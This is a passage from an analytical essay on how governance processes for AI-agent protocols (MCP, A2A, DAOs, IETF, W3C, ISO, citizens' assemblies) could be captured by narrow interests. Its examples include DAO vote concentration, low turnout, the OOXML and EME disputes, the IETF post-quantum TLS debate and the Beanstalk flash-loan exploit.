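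The assembly would probably need several months, including time to recruit members and prepare the evidence. That is too slow for an urgent security fault, but acceptable for a rule about anonymity. The organizer would also have some power over the result. For example, an organizer who asked only whether agents should admit to being machines would easily get a yes without hearing from the refuge.

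The bigger problem is that a worldwide assembly on agents would have no parliament to report to. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly had no power to change the constitution, but parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters approved the change the following year. MCP's two lead maintainers could promise to put a worldwide assembly's recommendations to their core maintainers and to publish reasons for any refusal, but under the project's current rules they could still veto the result.

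## Which process is hardest to capture

Suppose a company makes money from AI sales agents that customers mistake for humans. It would like to defeat the disclosure amendment, or weaken it until it has no effect. The company could buy votes, pay people to write the rules, or influence who judges the outcome. A narrow interest has captured the process if it gains control through any of these methods.

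Blocking one route to capture can leave another open. The IETF doesn't vote, so no one can buy votes there, but it relies on people whose employers pay for their time and on chairs who decide when an objection has been answered. At the Agentic AI Foundation, the eight platinum members already have reserved seats, so they have little need to capture the process.

### Buying votes in a DAO

A few large holders may already have enough tokens to decide a DAO's votes. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) found that ten voters held 57.86% of the voting power in Compound and 44.72% in Uniswap. On average, only 2.84 voters were needed to reach half the votes on a Compound proposal. Large holders sometimes have an obvious interest in the result. Alameda Research, a trading firm, started three Compound proposals, one of which passed. Its aim was to let people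 borrow against a form of bitcoin for which Alameda was one of the biggest issuers.

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, found a similar pattern in Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap up to December 2022. The top three or four voters could have decided almost every vote. But an outsider would have needed tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars to swing most of them, assuming nobody else changed their vote. These DAOs were therefore much easier for a few insiders to control than for an outsider.

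High token prices don't give lasting protection. All of Compound's circulating tokens were worth only about $186 million in March 2026. A company could also save money by persuading three large holders or by renting votes on a market.

Large holders don't always get their way, though. The venture capital firm a16z voted against launching Uniswap on another blockchain, BNB Chain, and lost. Some of the delegates to whom a16z had assigned votes voted for the launch.

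Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023), in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, looked for insiders in 872 DAOs that vote on a website called Snapshot. They used "contributors" to mean the owners, administrators and developers they could identify. In 66 DAOs, or about 7.5%, contributors cast a majority of the votes on average. That count includes people who contributed to one DAO and voted in another, so it doesn't quite show that a project's own team was in control. A DAO's own contributors decided at least one proposal in 178 DAOs, or about 20%. In the median DAO, contributors, whether to that DAO or another, had 4.26% of the votes. All of these figures may be too low, since an insider can vote from an account that nobody has linked to the project.

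The same researchers found that majority ownership of the tokens shifted in the days before about 15% of the 8,116 votes they checked. Some buyers may have had other reasons, but this is the pattern you would expect if people were buying tokens to win a particular vote.

In more recent data from Messias and Ide, which run to June 2025, one delegate controlled more than half of the delegated votes in the DAO of the Ethereum Name Service, which gives accounts readable names. It took 13 delegates to reach half in Compound and 16 in Uniswap. Compound's rise from 2.84 to 13 doesn't necessarily mean that power became less concentrated, because the earlier figure is based on votes cast on each proposal, while the later one is based on all delegated votes, including those of delegates who seldom vote. An account also isn't necessarily one person. An investor can split tokens among several accounts,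 and an exchange can hold the tokens of thousands of customers in one, as the Steem takeover showed.

### Joining in time to vote

Membership that is paid or easy to acquire can have much the same effect as a token. In 2007, national standards bodies in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) voted on Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for documents such as .docx files. Approval required two-thirds of the votes of "participating" members, which have the fullest voting rights, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. About ten countries upgraded to participating membership in the months before the ballot, and most of them voted yes.

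A group of Microsoft's business partners joined Sweden's national body shortly before it chose its position, and a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part. Microsoft called the offer a mistake. The Swedish body annulled its decision because one company had voted more than once.

OOXML narrowly failed in September 2007, with 53% of participating members in favour and 26% of all votes against. National bodies then met in Geneva to work through thousands of comments. Enough of them later changed their votes for the format to pass in 2008, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully.

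The influx also damaged the committee's later work. Several countries had joined the subcommittee on document formats, whose ballots were valid only if half of the participating members replied. In October 2007 Andy Updegrove, a lawyer who specializes in standards, reported that the newcomers had not answered any ballots since the vote on OOXML. Other projects stalled because too few members replied.

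ISO can demote a participating member that persistently fails to vote. That helps with the paralysis but comes too late to affect the vote that attracted the newcomers. Setting the list of voters before anyone files a proposal would be better. Compound's design has the same weakness as ISO's because it takes its snapshot two days after a proposal appears, when interested buyers already know what is at stake.

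Microsoft doesn't deserve the blame for every new member. IBM, which supported the rival OpenDocument format, also lobbied national bodies, and a country can have good reasons to join a committee when it takes up something important. But a committee needs members who will stay to vote on routine matters.

### Supplying the labour

Anyone may write an IETF draft, but someone has to pay for the months of work. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis by Khare and colleagues in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019.

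The group is still much larger than the ten voters who dominated Compound. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023), which uses the same team's mailing-list data, estimates that there were roughly 2,500 to 3,500 active participants. A tenth of that would be at least 250 people, although people who write drafts and people who post on lists are not quite the same population. The figures don't show how many of them worked for the same few companies.

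More recent figures for the W3C do compare organizations. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) measures inequality in participation with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. The index was 0.68 in the W3C's chartered groups, which do its official work, and 0.44 in its other groups, so participation was more unequal in the groups with more formal power. Large companies supply by far the most representatives, partly because they send bigger teams. The study didn't measure who edited the texts or chaired the groups, which may matter more.

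For agent protocols, the best evidence comes from Wang and Zhang, who compared ERC-8004 with A2A. They collected forum posts, code-review comments and other public contributions, and removed very short or automated messages. This left 4,323 records, 142 of them for ERC-8004 and 4,181 for A2A. They drew a network for each project, linking people who had posted in the same discussion, and measured how unequally the links were distributed:

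G = Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / (2N × Σdᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of links that person i has, N is the number of people, and the sum in the numerator covers every pair of people. The result was 0.804 for ERC-8004 and 0.779 for A2A. The top-three shares given earlier, 32.3% for ERC-8004 and 14.9% for A2A, are shares of these links. Two of A2A's top three people worked for Google and the third for Microsoft.

Wang and Zhang conclude that a small elite steers both projects, despite their very different formal rules. ERC-8004's top three people had the larger share, but A2A's were more dominant in proportion to their numbers. They made up only 0.4% of A2A's network of 771 people, while ERC-8004's top three made up 4.5% of a network of 67.

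The discussions also had different subjects. Trust and security accounted for 34.5% of the ERC-8004 records and 4.0% of the A2A records. People discussing A2A spent more time on documentation and tools. People discussing ERC-8004 were also more likely to hold the same positions as each other, which Wang and Zhang partly attribute to groupthink.

The comparison has serious limits. Because there are only 142 records, a few busy weeks on the forum could change ERC-8004's results. Wang and Zhang also couldn't see A2A's committee meetings, Google's internal design reviews or negotiations between partners, and the important decisions may happen there.

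The reported network also has too few links for the rule the paper describes. Most of the ERC-8004 data came from a single forum thread. Even if each of the 36 records from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, had a different author, at least 31 of the 67 people must have posted in that thread. Linking those 31 to each other would produce 465 links, but the paper reports only 65 in total. Wang and Zhang must have used a narrower rule, which is a reason to treat the two Gini figures with some caution.

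Most importantly, neither project held a token vote, so the comparison can't show whether a DAO is easier to capture than a committee of companies. It measures who takes part in public discussion, but in A2A eight committee members decide contested questions no matter how many other people comment.

Contributing labour is still a good way to influence the disclosure amendment. A company could lend the project a capable engineer to edit the text, and the engineer might propose that an agent need only disclose what it is "where practicable". Nobody would have to lie or break a rule. A volunteer from the tenants' association might miss the phrase, or notice it but have no time to argue. One remedy is to pay for the other side's time, as the EU does when it funds groups representing consumers, workers and the environment to take part in European standards work.

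### Overruling objections at the W3C

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page play video protected by digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification at the W3C. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, warned that security researchers and people who adapt videos for disabled viewers could be sued under laws against bypassing DRM. It asked W3C members to promise not to sue people for such work if it was otherwise lawful.

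The members didn't agree on such a promise. In July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the specification over formal objections. The EFF then gathered enough support for the first member appeal in the W3C's history. Members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and the EFF resigned when the W3C published the standard that September.

The companies' role was public, the objectors got an appeal, and nearly two-thirds of those voting for or against supported the decision. But the voters were organizations that paid to belong. Most security researchers and disabled viewers had no vote on a rule that could expose them, or people helping them, to a lawsuit.

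In 2023 the W3C transferred the director's role in such disputes to the council that now rules on formal objections. The outcome now depends less on one person, and the council must publish its reasons. But paying members elect most of the council, so it might well have reached the same decision on EME. If the tenants' association objected to a weak disclosure rule, it would get a better explanation than the EFF got, but much the same electorate would have chosen the judges.

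### The TLS appeals

The IETF leaves even more to its judges, because it can't settle disputes by vote. Since 2025 it has been arguing about Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic. Engineers are adding ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to resist attack by future quantum computers. A "hybrid" version combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both, while a "pure" version uses ML-KEM alone.

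Supporters of the pure version want a simpler option for buyers whose rules call for it, including those who follow US National Security Agency (NSA) requirements. Daniel J. Bernstein and several other cryptographers think dropping the second layer is reckless. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM, anyone who has recorded traffic protected by the pure version could then read it.

In April 2025 the TLS working group's chairs asked whether to adopt the pure draft, and two weeks later they declared consensus to adopt it. Bernstein appealed to the steering group, the IESG. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG denied the appeal without deciding whether there had been consensus. It ruled that an area director had been entitled to set the complaint aside because Bernstein had included a notice refusing the IETF some of its usual rights to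 modify contributions. The two security area directors took no part in the ruling.

Bernstein tried again, and the IESG (2025) recognized that the question of consensus was unresolved. A reviewer then agreed with the chairs, more than six months after their original decision. Bernstein continued to dispute the decision in an April 2026 complaint (cr.yp.to, 2026), which accuses an area director of overstating support and understating opposition.

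Publishing the draft was just as contentious. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) describes three rounds of final comments in the working group, the first of which ended in December 2025 without consensus. In a mailing-list thread, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, an opponent of the draft wrote that the second round had gone 22 to 21 against publication. They also complained that the chairs were holding Bernstein's messages for approval during the third round, and that an NSA employee had backed the draft in their first message to the list. In the same post, the opponent told outsiders how to take part.

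Someone replying in the same thread objected that this was not a vote and that chairs could ignore dozens of people who had only just turned up. The same person added that the NSA employee was well known at IETF meetings. Each side therefore suspected the other of packing the discussion.

On 19 July 2026, co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. By Ivezic's account, the chairs estimated that "roughly 7/10" of the respondents who were already taking part or had shown relevant expertise were in favour. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked what the numbers were and how the chairs had weighed them. Salowey replied that the messages were public, that rough consensus has no fixed threshold, and that the chairs would not release further analysis.

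Counting opinions is a poor way to settle such a bitter dispute. Resnick's principles allow a chair to discount a crowd of newcomers, but they also require the group to deal with each objection on its merits, and a ratio doesn't show that the group has done so. Ivezic thinks the decision to publish was defensible but makes a similar criticism of the counting. If a chair approved an exemption from the disclosure amendment because seven in ten experts liked it, the women's refuge would reasonably want to know who had counted as an expert.

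Still, the evidence that the NSA captured the IETF is weak. Standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi also asked for a stable document they could refer to. Objections also improved the text. For example, the authors added a warning after one participant pointed out that ML-KEM shows the other side raw output from a computer's random-number generator.

The pure version also has a lower status than the hybrid one. The IESG approved the hybrid version as a Proposed Standard, while the pure draft is meant to be an Informational document, labeled as one on whose suitability the IETF takes no position. The cryptographer Tanja Lange, a critic, expects readers to treat the document as an endorsement anyway.

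The Internet Architecture Board denied Bernstein's most recent appeal on 30 June 2026. Participants were citing its answer in the argument, so the board later issued a clarification, which *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* quotes. The IESG's *Last Call* then opened the pure draft to comments from the whole IETF. Comments closed on 13 August, leaving the steering group to decide on publication. Bernstein posted another update the next day (cr.yp.to, *NSA and IETF, part 9*, 2026). The hybrid version has since become RFC 10024, according to Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026).

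The same working group had a similar argument over digital signatures. The IETF's *Document Action* records that the steering group approved a pure version there as well, and that an appeal against it failed because of a notice restricting derivative works. Appeals protect people from a biased judge only if someone eventually answers the complaint itself. Requiring chairs to publish the main objections with a short answer to each would help, and the W3C's council already does something similar.

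### Drawing the judges by lot

At the IETF, area directors appoint working group chairs, and a committee drawn by lot selects the area directors. A company that wanted friendly chairs could try to fill that committee with its own employees.

Suppose one firm supplies 30% of a large pool of volunteers, and the committee has ten voting seats. With no limit on seats per employer, the firm would get three seats on average. Its chance of getting a majority of six or more is

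P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7%. That seems low, but the draw happens every year. If the firm kept up its share of the pool for ten years, it would have about a 38% chance of winning a majority at least once, and the leaders chosen by that committee would serve for two years or so.

A cap of two seats per employer, like the IETF's, would make it impossible for the firm to win a majority. The firm would still get both seats about 85% of the time, so it would nearly always be represented.

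The cap works only if people are honest about whom they work for. A company could get around it by hiring independent consultants, funding a friendly research group or supplying volunteers through a subsidiary with another name. The rules could require volunteers to declare clients and grants as well as employers, on penalty of removal. This wouldn't catch everyone, but a company would need several people to keep the secret, and a scandal might harm it more than the seats would help.

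### What it would take to defeat the disclosure amendment

The company with the human-sounding sales agents would face different obstacles in each process.

| Process | What the company would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | A veto from one of the two lead maintainers | The lead should explain the veto in public |
| A2A | Three allies on the committee if it has a seat, or four if it doesn't | Rival companies may prefer disclosure |
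| Token vote | More tokens than the supporters, or help from a few large holders | The price of the tokens |
| IETF | A chair who finds its objections unanswered | Appeals, and leaders chosen by a capped lottery |
| W3C | A council ruling or a majority of voting members | One vote per member, and published reasons |
| Regulator | Officials or legislators who accept its arguments | Elections, courts and public scrutiny |
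| Assembly drawn by lot | Influence over the question, the briefing or the body that receives the result | Nobody knows the members in advance |

In theory, MCP looks like the easiest process to capture, because one person can stop an amendment. A token vote may be easier for an outsider to capture, since an outsider can buy tokens from anyone but can't buy a lead maintainer's job. Both become more dangerous when a few people hold most of the power, which the DAO studies suggest often happens when votes are sold on an open market.

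Among the standing bodies that write protocols, the IETF is probably the hardest for one company to take over quickly, because of rough consensus and the capped lottery. It is much less able to resist a company that pays good engineers to take part for ten years. Some of those engineers will become chairs because they are knowledgeable and well liked, and they may sincerely share their employer's view of what is practical.

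An assembly drawn by lot should resist that kind of slow influence better, since its members serve briefly and don't need an employer to pay for years of participation. Its organizer would have to be independent of the companies and let both the refuge and the tenants' association check the question. But there is little evidence of how well an assembly would resist real pressure, because the public exercises on AI so far have been advisory and companies have had no strong reason to try to capture one.

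## What low turnout does to a decision

A company that wants to vote down the disclosure amendment in a DAO faces one main obstacle, the cost of buying enough tokens. Low turnout reduces that cost, because most holders never vote and the company only has to outvote those who do. Low turnout also weakens a decision's mandate, since people who had no part in a decision have less reason to accept it.

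A process can lack a mandate without being vulnerable to vote-buying, and vice versa. If all eight members of A2A's committee vote, turnout is 100% and nobody can buy a ninth seat, but the result still has no mandate from the tenant who answers the phone. If every resident of a housing co-operative votes with tokens worth a cent each, the decision has a strong mandate, but a developer could buy most of the votes for very little money.

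### How few tokens vote

Researchers have measured turnout in DAOs in several ways. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) followed Compound and Uniswap until March 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues averaged the last five votes in each of 26 DAOs as of March 2024. Nethermind's *Part 2*, a 2025 risk analysis, covers the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) covers a family of DAOs on the Internet Computer, a separate blockchain. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures. It averaged up to 20 recent votes per DAO in October 2026 and had usable turnout data for 50 DAOs.

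| Source | DAOs | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Fritsch and colleagues | Compound and Uniswap | Under 10% of all tokens |
| Feichtinger and colleagues | 26 on Ethereum and related networks | 5% of all tokens; 34% of delegated tokens in the 20 DAOs that required delegation |
| Nethermind | Arbitrum | 4–5% of votable tokens; 40–60% of delegated tokens |
| Madhwal and colleagues | 50 | Median 4.3% of all tokens, mean 9.4% |
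| *Democracy for DAOs* | Internet Computer DAOs | About 64% of voting power |

Turnout looks lower when it is measured against all tokens, including those that nobody can vote with. Only about two-thirds of Compound's and Uniswap's tokens were in circulation in 2022, so 10% of all tokens meant 15% of those that anyone could use. Averages can also overstate turnout at the typical DAO. In Feichtinger and colleagues' data, turnout was 47% at Curve, which gives votes only to people who lock up their tokens, but averaged about 3.6% across the other 25 DAOs.

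Company shareholders vote at much higher rates than token holders in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Fritsch and colleagues cite a participation rate of about 70% for US companies. *Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs*, an analysis on Arbitrum's forum, reports that holders voted about 2.7 billion of 3.2 billion shares at a recent Tesla meeting.

### What it costs to outvote everyone

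Take a DAO with 100 million tokens at 10 cents each, in which 5% of the tokens usually vote. A buyer whom all the usual voters oppose needs just over 5 million tokens, bought from people who don't vote:

100,000,000 × 5% × $0.10 = $500,000

If everyone voted, the buyer would need half of all the tokens, which would cost $5 million. The usual voters seldom all agree. If they split 3 million to 2 million against the buyer, about 1 million extra tokens, costing $100,000, would reverse the result.

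A quorum raises the cost of buying a decision only if it exceeds the number of votes the buyer already needs. A quorum of 4 million would make no difference to someone who has to buy 5 million votes. A quorum of 10 million votes in favour would double the cost to $1 million, but then the usual voters couldn't pass anything by themselves.

In practice, quorums are often too low or too high. Madhwal and colleagues found 38 DAOs where the delegated votes could reach the quorum, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could reach it alone, though that delegate might still lose the vote. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum exceeded the total delegated votes.

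The protection also depends on the token's price. Aave's most demanding votes need 1.04 million tokens in favour. That is only 6.5% of the supply, so the quorum doesn't require broad support, but it makes control expensive because that many tokens cost about $182 million in December 2025. At Scroll, another network built on Ethereum, a commenter in *[RFC] Emergency Quorum Adjustment* priced a quorum of 1.6 million tokens at roughly $160,000.

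A high quorum helps a company that wants to block the disclosure amendment. Nethermind calculated that a quarter of Arbitrum's past proposals would have failed if just four delegates hadn't voted. The company could try to persuade four people not to vote, which would be cheaper than buying millions of tokens and much harder to notice.

Opponents of a hostile buyer can also raise the cost by bringing out more voters. If holders of another 5 million tokens voted against the buyer in the example, the price of winning would double to $1 million. But opponents need time to bring those voters out. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs and found 11 that wait between one and seven days before voting starts, and eight that don't wait at all. Where holders must delegate before they can vote, a holder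 who hasn't delegated and first hears about the proposal after the snapshot can't vote on it.

In November 2023, Indexed Finance, an almost abandoned investment project, narrowly voted down an attempt to take its remaining funds. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how a buyer spent ten hours acquiring tokens and then proposed the takeover, which enough holders opposed after a founder appealed for help. Six days later someone else tried with more tokens, and there weren't enough opposing votes. The defenders had already started a vote to lock the funds away for ever, which would have left the attacker with nothing, and the attacker settled for about $10,000.

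A thin market is another obstacle. On many exchanges a program sells tokens from a pool and raises the price as the pool empties, keeping the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant. If the pool holds T tokens and D dollars, then buying B tokens costs, before fees,

D × B / (T − B)

If a pool holds 10 million tokens and $1 million, the starting price is 10 cents, but buying 5 million tokens costs $1 million instead of $500,000 because the price rises as the buyer takes tokens out. If the pool holds 6 million tokens and $600,000, the same purchase costs $3 million. The buyer could recover most of this by selling back to the pool, unless other holders had sold at the inflated price first. Feichtinger and colleagues found only two DAOs out of 26 where the pools they checked held more tokens than holders usually voted with. They didn't count tokens for sale on centralized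 exchanges.

Large purchases push up the token price, so a modest rise in turnout can deter a buyer more than the simple calculation suggests. Nethermind estimated that a buyer would need 200 million tokens to control an ordinary Arbitrum vote, at a net cost of about $7 million if they borrowed some of the tokens and insured other tokens against a fall in price. If honest delegates cast another 30 million votes, that cost could almost double.

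### Synthetify and Abracadabra

Synthetify's DAO, on the Solana blockchain, had been inactive since December 2022. In 2023 an attacker bought enough tokens to make proposals and to outweigh the three largest holders. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was watching. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. In October the attacker submitted another proposal, with hidden code that let them withdraw the DAO's funds, and it passed without opposition.

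Everything the attacker did was on a public ledger, but that didn't prevent the attack. A longer voting period might not have helped either, because 20 earlier votes had given holders plenty of warning. The DAO needed someone with a duty to read proposals. The IETF has such people in its steering group, which must review a draft even if nobody on the mailing list has commented.

A vote can meet its quorum with almost no voters, as happened at Abracadabra. Its DAO governed a lending service that once held more than $6 billion and issued MIM, a token meant to be worth a dollar. In June 2026 the DAO voted to hand the project to new managers. Goverland (2026), a site that tracks DAO votes, recorded 5.51 billion SPELL, the project's governance token, in favour and none against, which was 184% of the quorum. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims*, reports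 that only two voters cast all of those tokens.

By September, the project had only $900,000 of usable backing for 22 million MIM, by its own account. A proposal to close it and pay MIM holders four cents on the dollar received about 100 million SPELL in votes, far below the quorum of 3 billion. In October the proposal returned with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth about $26,000. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) found that only two voters took part, as before. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, most of them bought with money from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The other 296 million votes came from that wallet.

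According to the proposal, the change was needed because only about 1 billion SPELL existed, so no vote could reach a quorum of 3 billion, and the former team members who could change the setting were unreachable. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 5.51 billion votes in June, unless most of the tokens had since disappeared. Even if the explanation was true, the proposal applied the lower quorum to its own vote. Snapshot, the voting website, still displayed the proposal as rejected.

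Turnout was close to 40% of the token supply given in the proposal, far above the usual level for a DAO. But there were only two voters, and one was the treasury, so the turnout is weak evidence of a mandate. Companies generally can't vote their own shares, for good reason. MIM holders, who stood to lose 96 cents on the dollar, had no vote unless they also owned SPELL.

A DAO can lower its quorum more honestly. In early 2026 Arbitrum passed ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026), which ties the quorum to the number of delegated tokens. For changes to its constitution, the new rule is

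quorum = min{450 million, max{150 million, 0.5 × delegated tokens}}

With about 349 million tokens delegated, the new quorum is roughly 174 million, down from about 217 million. The proposal had to pass under the old quorum first, and the new one can't fall below 150 million however few holders delegate. A critic in *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* warned that about $17 million worth of votes would now meet the quorum and probably decide almost anything. A reply in the same thread argued that the change makes it harder to block good proposals by not voting. Both can be right, since a lower quorum helps buyers who want to pass a proposal and hurts those who want to block one. An agent-norms DAO should at least copy Arbitrum in requiring a quorum change to pass under the old quorum first, so that nobody could weaken the quorum and delete the disclosure rule in the same vote.

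### ICANN's election and the W3C's ballots

Votes by people or organizations can suffer from low turnout too. In 2000, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, let the public elect five of its directors online. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register. About 158,000 people registered, some 76,000 activated their membership with a code sent by post, and about 34,000 voted.

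About 45% of activated members voted, but they were fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's internet users. Members across Africa cast 130 votes in total for their director. A candidate with no money could have won that seat by persuading 100 friends to register, so one vote per person doesn't necessarily make control expensive.

A director elected on low turnout can still hold an institution to account. In the ICANN election, North American voters chose Karl Auerbach, a critic of the organization, who later sued it for access to its records and won. ICANN abandoned direct elections in its 2002 reforms, and a nominating committee now chooses many of its directors.

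In 2017, the W3C's members voted on an appeal over copy protection for web video, one of the most bitterly disputed questions in the organization's history. The W3C had a little under 500 members, and they cast 185 ballots, including abstentions, so roughly four in ten took part. Because each member had only one vote, buying the result would have been difficult even at that turnout. But full turnout would have added only more organizations that pay for membership.

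### What silence means

The IETF has no quorum because it has no list of members from which to calculate one. A quorum could also stall work, as it did at ISO when newcomers stopped voting after the ballot on Microsoft's document format, leaving other projects without enough votes to proceed. In the IETF, five engineers can finish a specification that nobody else cares about, though one outsider with a good objection can delay it.

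This makes it hard to control a decision by numbers alone, but the outcome depends heavily on who happens to be reading. If a chair asks a working group whether a rule will break a chain of three agents, and several people who have built such chains raise no problem, their silence is some evidence that the rule will work. It would be better evidence if they said they had tested it. Silence from people who have never seen the draft is not evidence, and on a mailing list the chair can't tell people who are satisfied from people who have given up arguing.

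The tenant's silence therefore can't count as consent to a conduct rule. The chair could write to tenants' groups and women's refuges before the last call, and record who had replied. Readers could then see whether the group had heard from anyone outside the industry, and nobody would have to set a minimum number of replies.

Some DAOs treat silence as consent. Pahari and colleagues describe "optimistic" votes at Lido and Frax, where a proposal passes unless enough token holders vote against it. Only approved people can start these votes, because otherwise an attacker could wear voters out with harmful proposals. This is a sensible way to approve routine payments, but it would be a bad way to change what agents may hide from strangers, because those strangers could object only if they noticed the proposal and owned tokens.

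### Delegation, pay and lotteries

Delegation increases turnout because one delegate can vote for hundreds of holders who would otherwise not vote. If turnout in the example DAO rose from 5% to 15%, the cost of outvoting everyone else would rise from $500,000 to $1.5 million. But holders have to delegate first, and at Arbitrum the delegated share of votable tokens fell from 15% to 7.5% in a year.

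Delegation does less to strengthen the mandate. Madhwal and colleagues found that the ten largest delegates held a median of 98% of delegated votes. Fritsch and colleagues found that in Compound and Uniswap, more than 90% of the delegated votes in 2022 belonged to delegates with one dominant backer, and some of these delegates may have been large holders using a second account. In the Ethereum Name Service's DAO the figure was about 40%, so delegation can represent a wider community. Large delegates didn't often overrule small ones, and in Compound the two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals.

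Paying people to vote also has a mixed record. The Internet Computer DAOs combine voting rewards with locked tokens and automatic copying of other accounts' votes. Their 64% turnout is a share of locked voting power, so it isn't comparable with a turnout of 5% of all tokens elsewhere. Nobody can tell from it how much the rewards contributed. Most of these DAOs approved more than 90% of proposals. Voters may have agreed with the proposals, or they may have been collecting rewards without reading much.

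Arbitrum began paying active delegates in 2024, yet participation fell from 8% of votable tokens to between 4% and 5% over about a year. Most of this drop came from growth of about 45% in the number of votable tokens, which alone would have reduced participation to 5.5%. The payments may have prevented a worse fall, but they didn't bring in enough new votes to keep up with that growth. For the disclosure amendment, it would make more sense to pay the refuge for the days it spends studying a draft than to pay thousands of token holders to vote.

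Random selection still involves few people, but it changes how they are chosen. If 60% of the public supported the disclosure amendment, a truly random panel of 150 would have a majority for it about 99% of the time. A token vote with a million voters could easily misrepresent the public's view, because the people who buy tokens differ from the people who get the calls.

Real panels aren't random, because people can decline. Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by six House of Commons committees in 2019, invited 30,000 households and received about 1,750 acceptances, or just under 6%. The organizers chose 110 of these people to match the population in their concern about climate change as well as the usual traits, and paid them £150 per weekend. Almost all of them attended. Pay and a clear duty can therefore keep people participating once they have agreed to serve. Matching can correct for some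 refusals, but not all. For example, a woman in hiding is unlikely to answer a letter that asks for her name and address, even if it reaches her.

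## Borrowed, bought and duplicated votes

High turnout makes control of a DAO more expensive to buy, but someone who needs the votes for only a few seconds may be able to borrow them. A flash loan lets anyone borrow tokens without collateral, as long as they repay within the same blockchain transaction. A transaction can bundle many steps, and the blockchain carries out either all of them or none. If the borrower can't repay, the loan is reversed along with every other step, so lenders risk little and charge small fees. A DAO is vulnerable to flash loans when it lets someone acquire votes, pass a proposal and carry it out in one transaction.

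### How an attacker borrowed control of Beanstalk

Beanstalk, a service on Ethereum, issued a token designed to be worth a dollar, called Bean. People who deposited certain tokens with it received votes. Normally nobody could carry out a proposal until voting had closed. Under an emergency rule, though, a proposal that was at least 24 hours old could take effect as soon as it had two-thirds of the votes. In April 2022 an attacker used the emergency rule in five steps:

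1. The attacker deposited enough Beans to file two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The other would hand over Beanstalk's assets, using a program the attacker hadn't yet published, so nobody could read it.
2. A day later, the attacker took out flash loans worth about $1 billion.
3. The attacker exchanged this money for tokens that carried votes in Beanstalk, and deposited them.
4. The attacker invoked the emergency rule. Beanstalk's program checked the proposal's age and its share of the votes, then transferred the assets.
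5. The attacker exchanged the borrowed tokens back, repaid the loans and kept the rest.

Everything after the first step happened in a single transaction. The deposit created new votes, so the attacker needed twice as many as everyone else combined to reach two-thirds. Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, puts the attacker's share at about 79%, nearly four times everyone else's combined. Feichtinger and colleagues give the damage as $182 million and the attacker's profit as about $76 million. Much of the difference was in Beans, which the project's team later destroyed. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' account, reports that about $77 million in non-Bean assets was stolen from users.

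The emergency procedure counted votes at the moment of execution. Counting them from a snapshot taken when the attacker filed the proposal would have stopped the attack, because the attacker took out the loans a day later. Beanstalk's leads conceded in a statement quoted by CoinDesk (2022) that they had not used a vote measure resistant to flash loans. The 24-hour wait didn't help because it set a minimum age for the proposal but not for the votes.

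In *Hack Analysis*, the security analyst gmhacker.eth blames the attack on letting someone vote and execute in the same transaction. Separating those steps would also have worked, since the attacker would have had to repay the loans before using the result. But the snapshot is the better fix, because without it someone with a billion dollars of their own could still have used the money to win the vote a day after filing the proposal.

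### What the defences cost

A snapshot defeats flash loans because it records balances at the end of an earlier block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. By then the borrower has repaid the loan. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a snapshot also excludes newcomers from the vote. If a DAO takes its snapshot when someone files a proposal, an attacker can buy tokens quietly beforehand, and opponents can't respond by buying or delegating more. A later snapshot lets both sides gather votes, but it also allows the kind of late joining that helped Microsoft's document format at ISO.

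Curve's system of locked tokens is another defence. Locks last up to four years, and a holder's voting power shrinks as the lock runs down. Wango and colleagues report no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting. But holders lose access to their money, and people who joined early may keep a lot of influence after their interests have changed.

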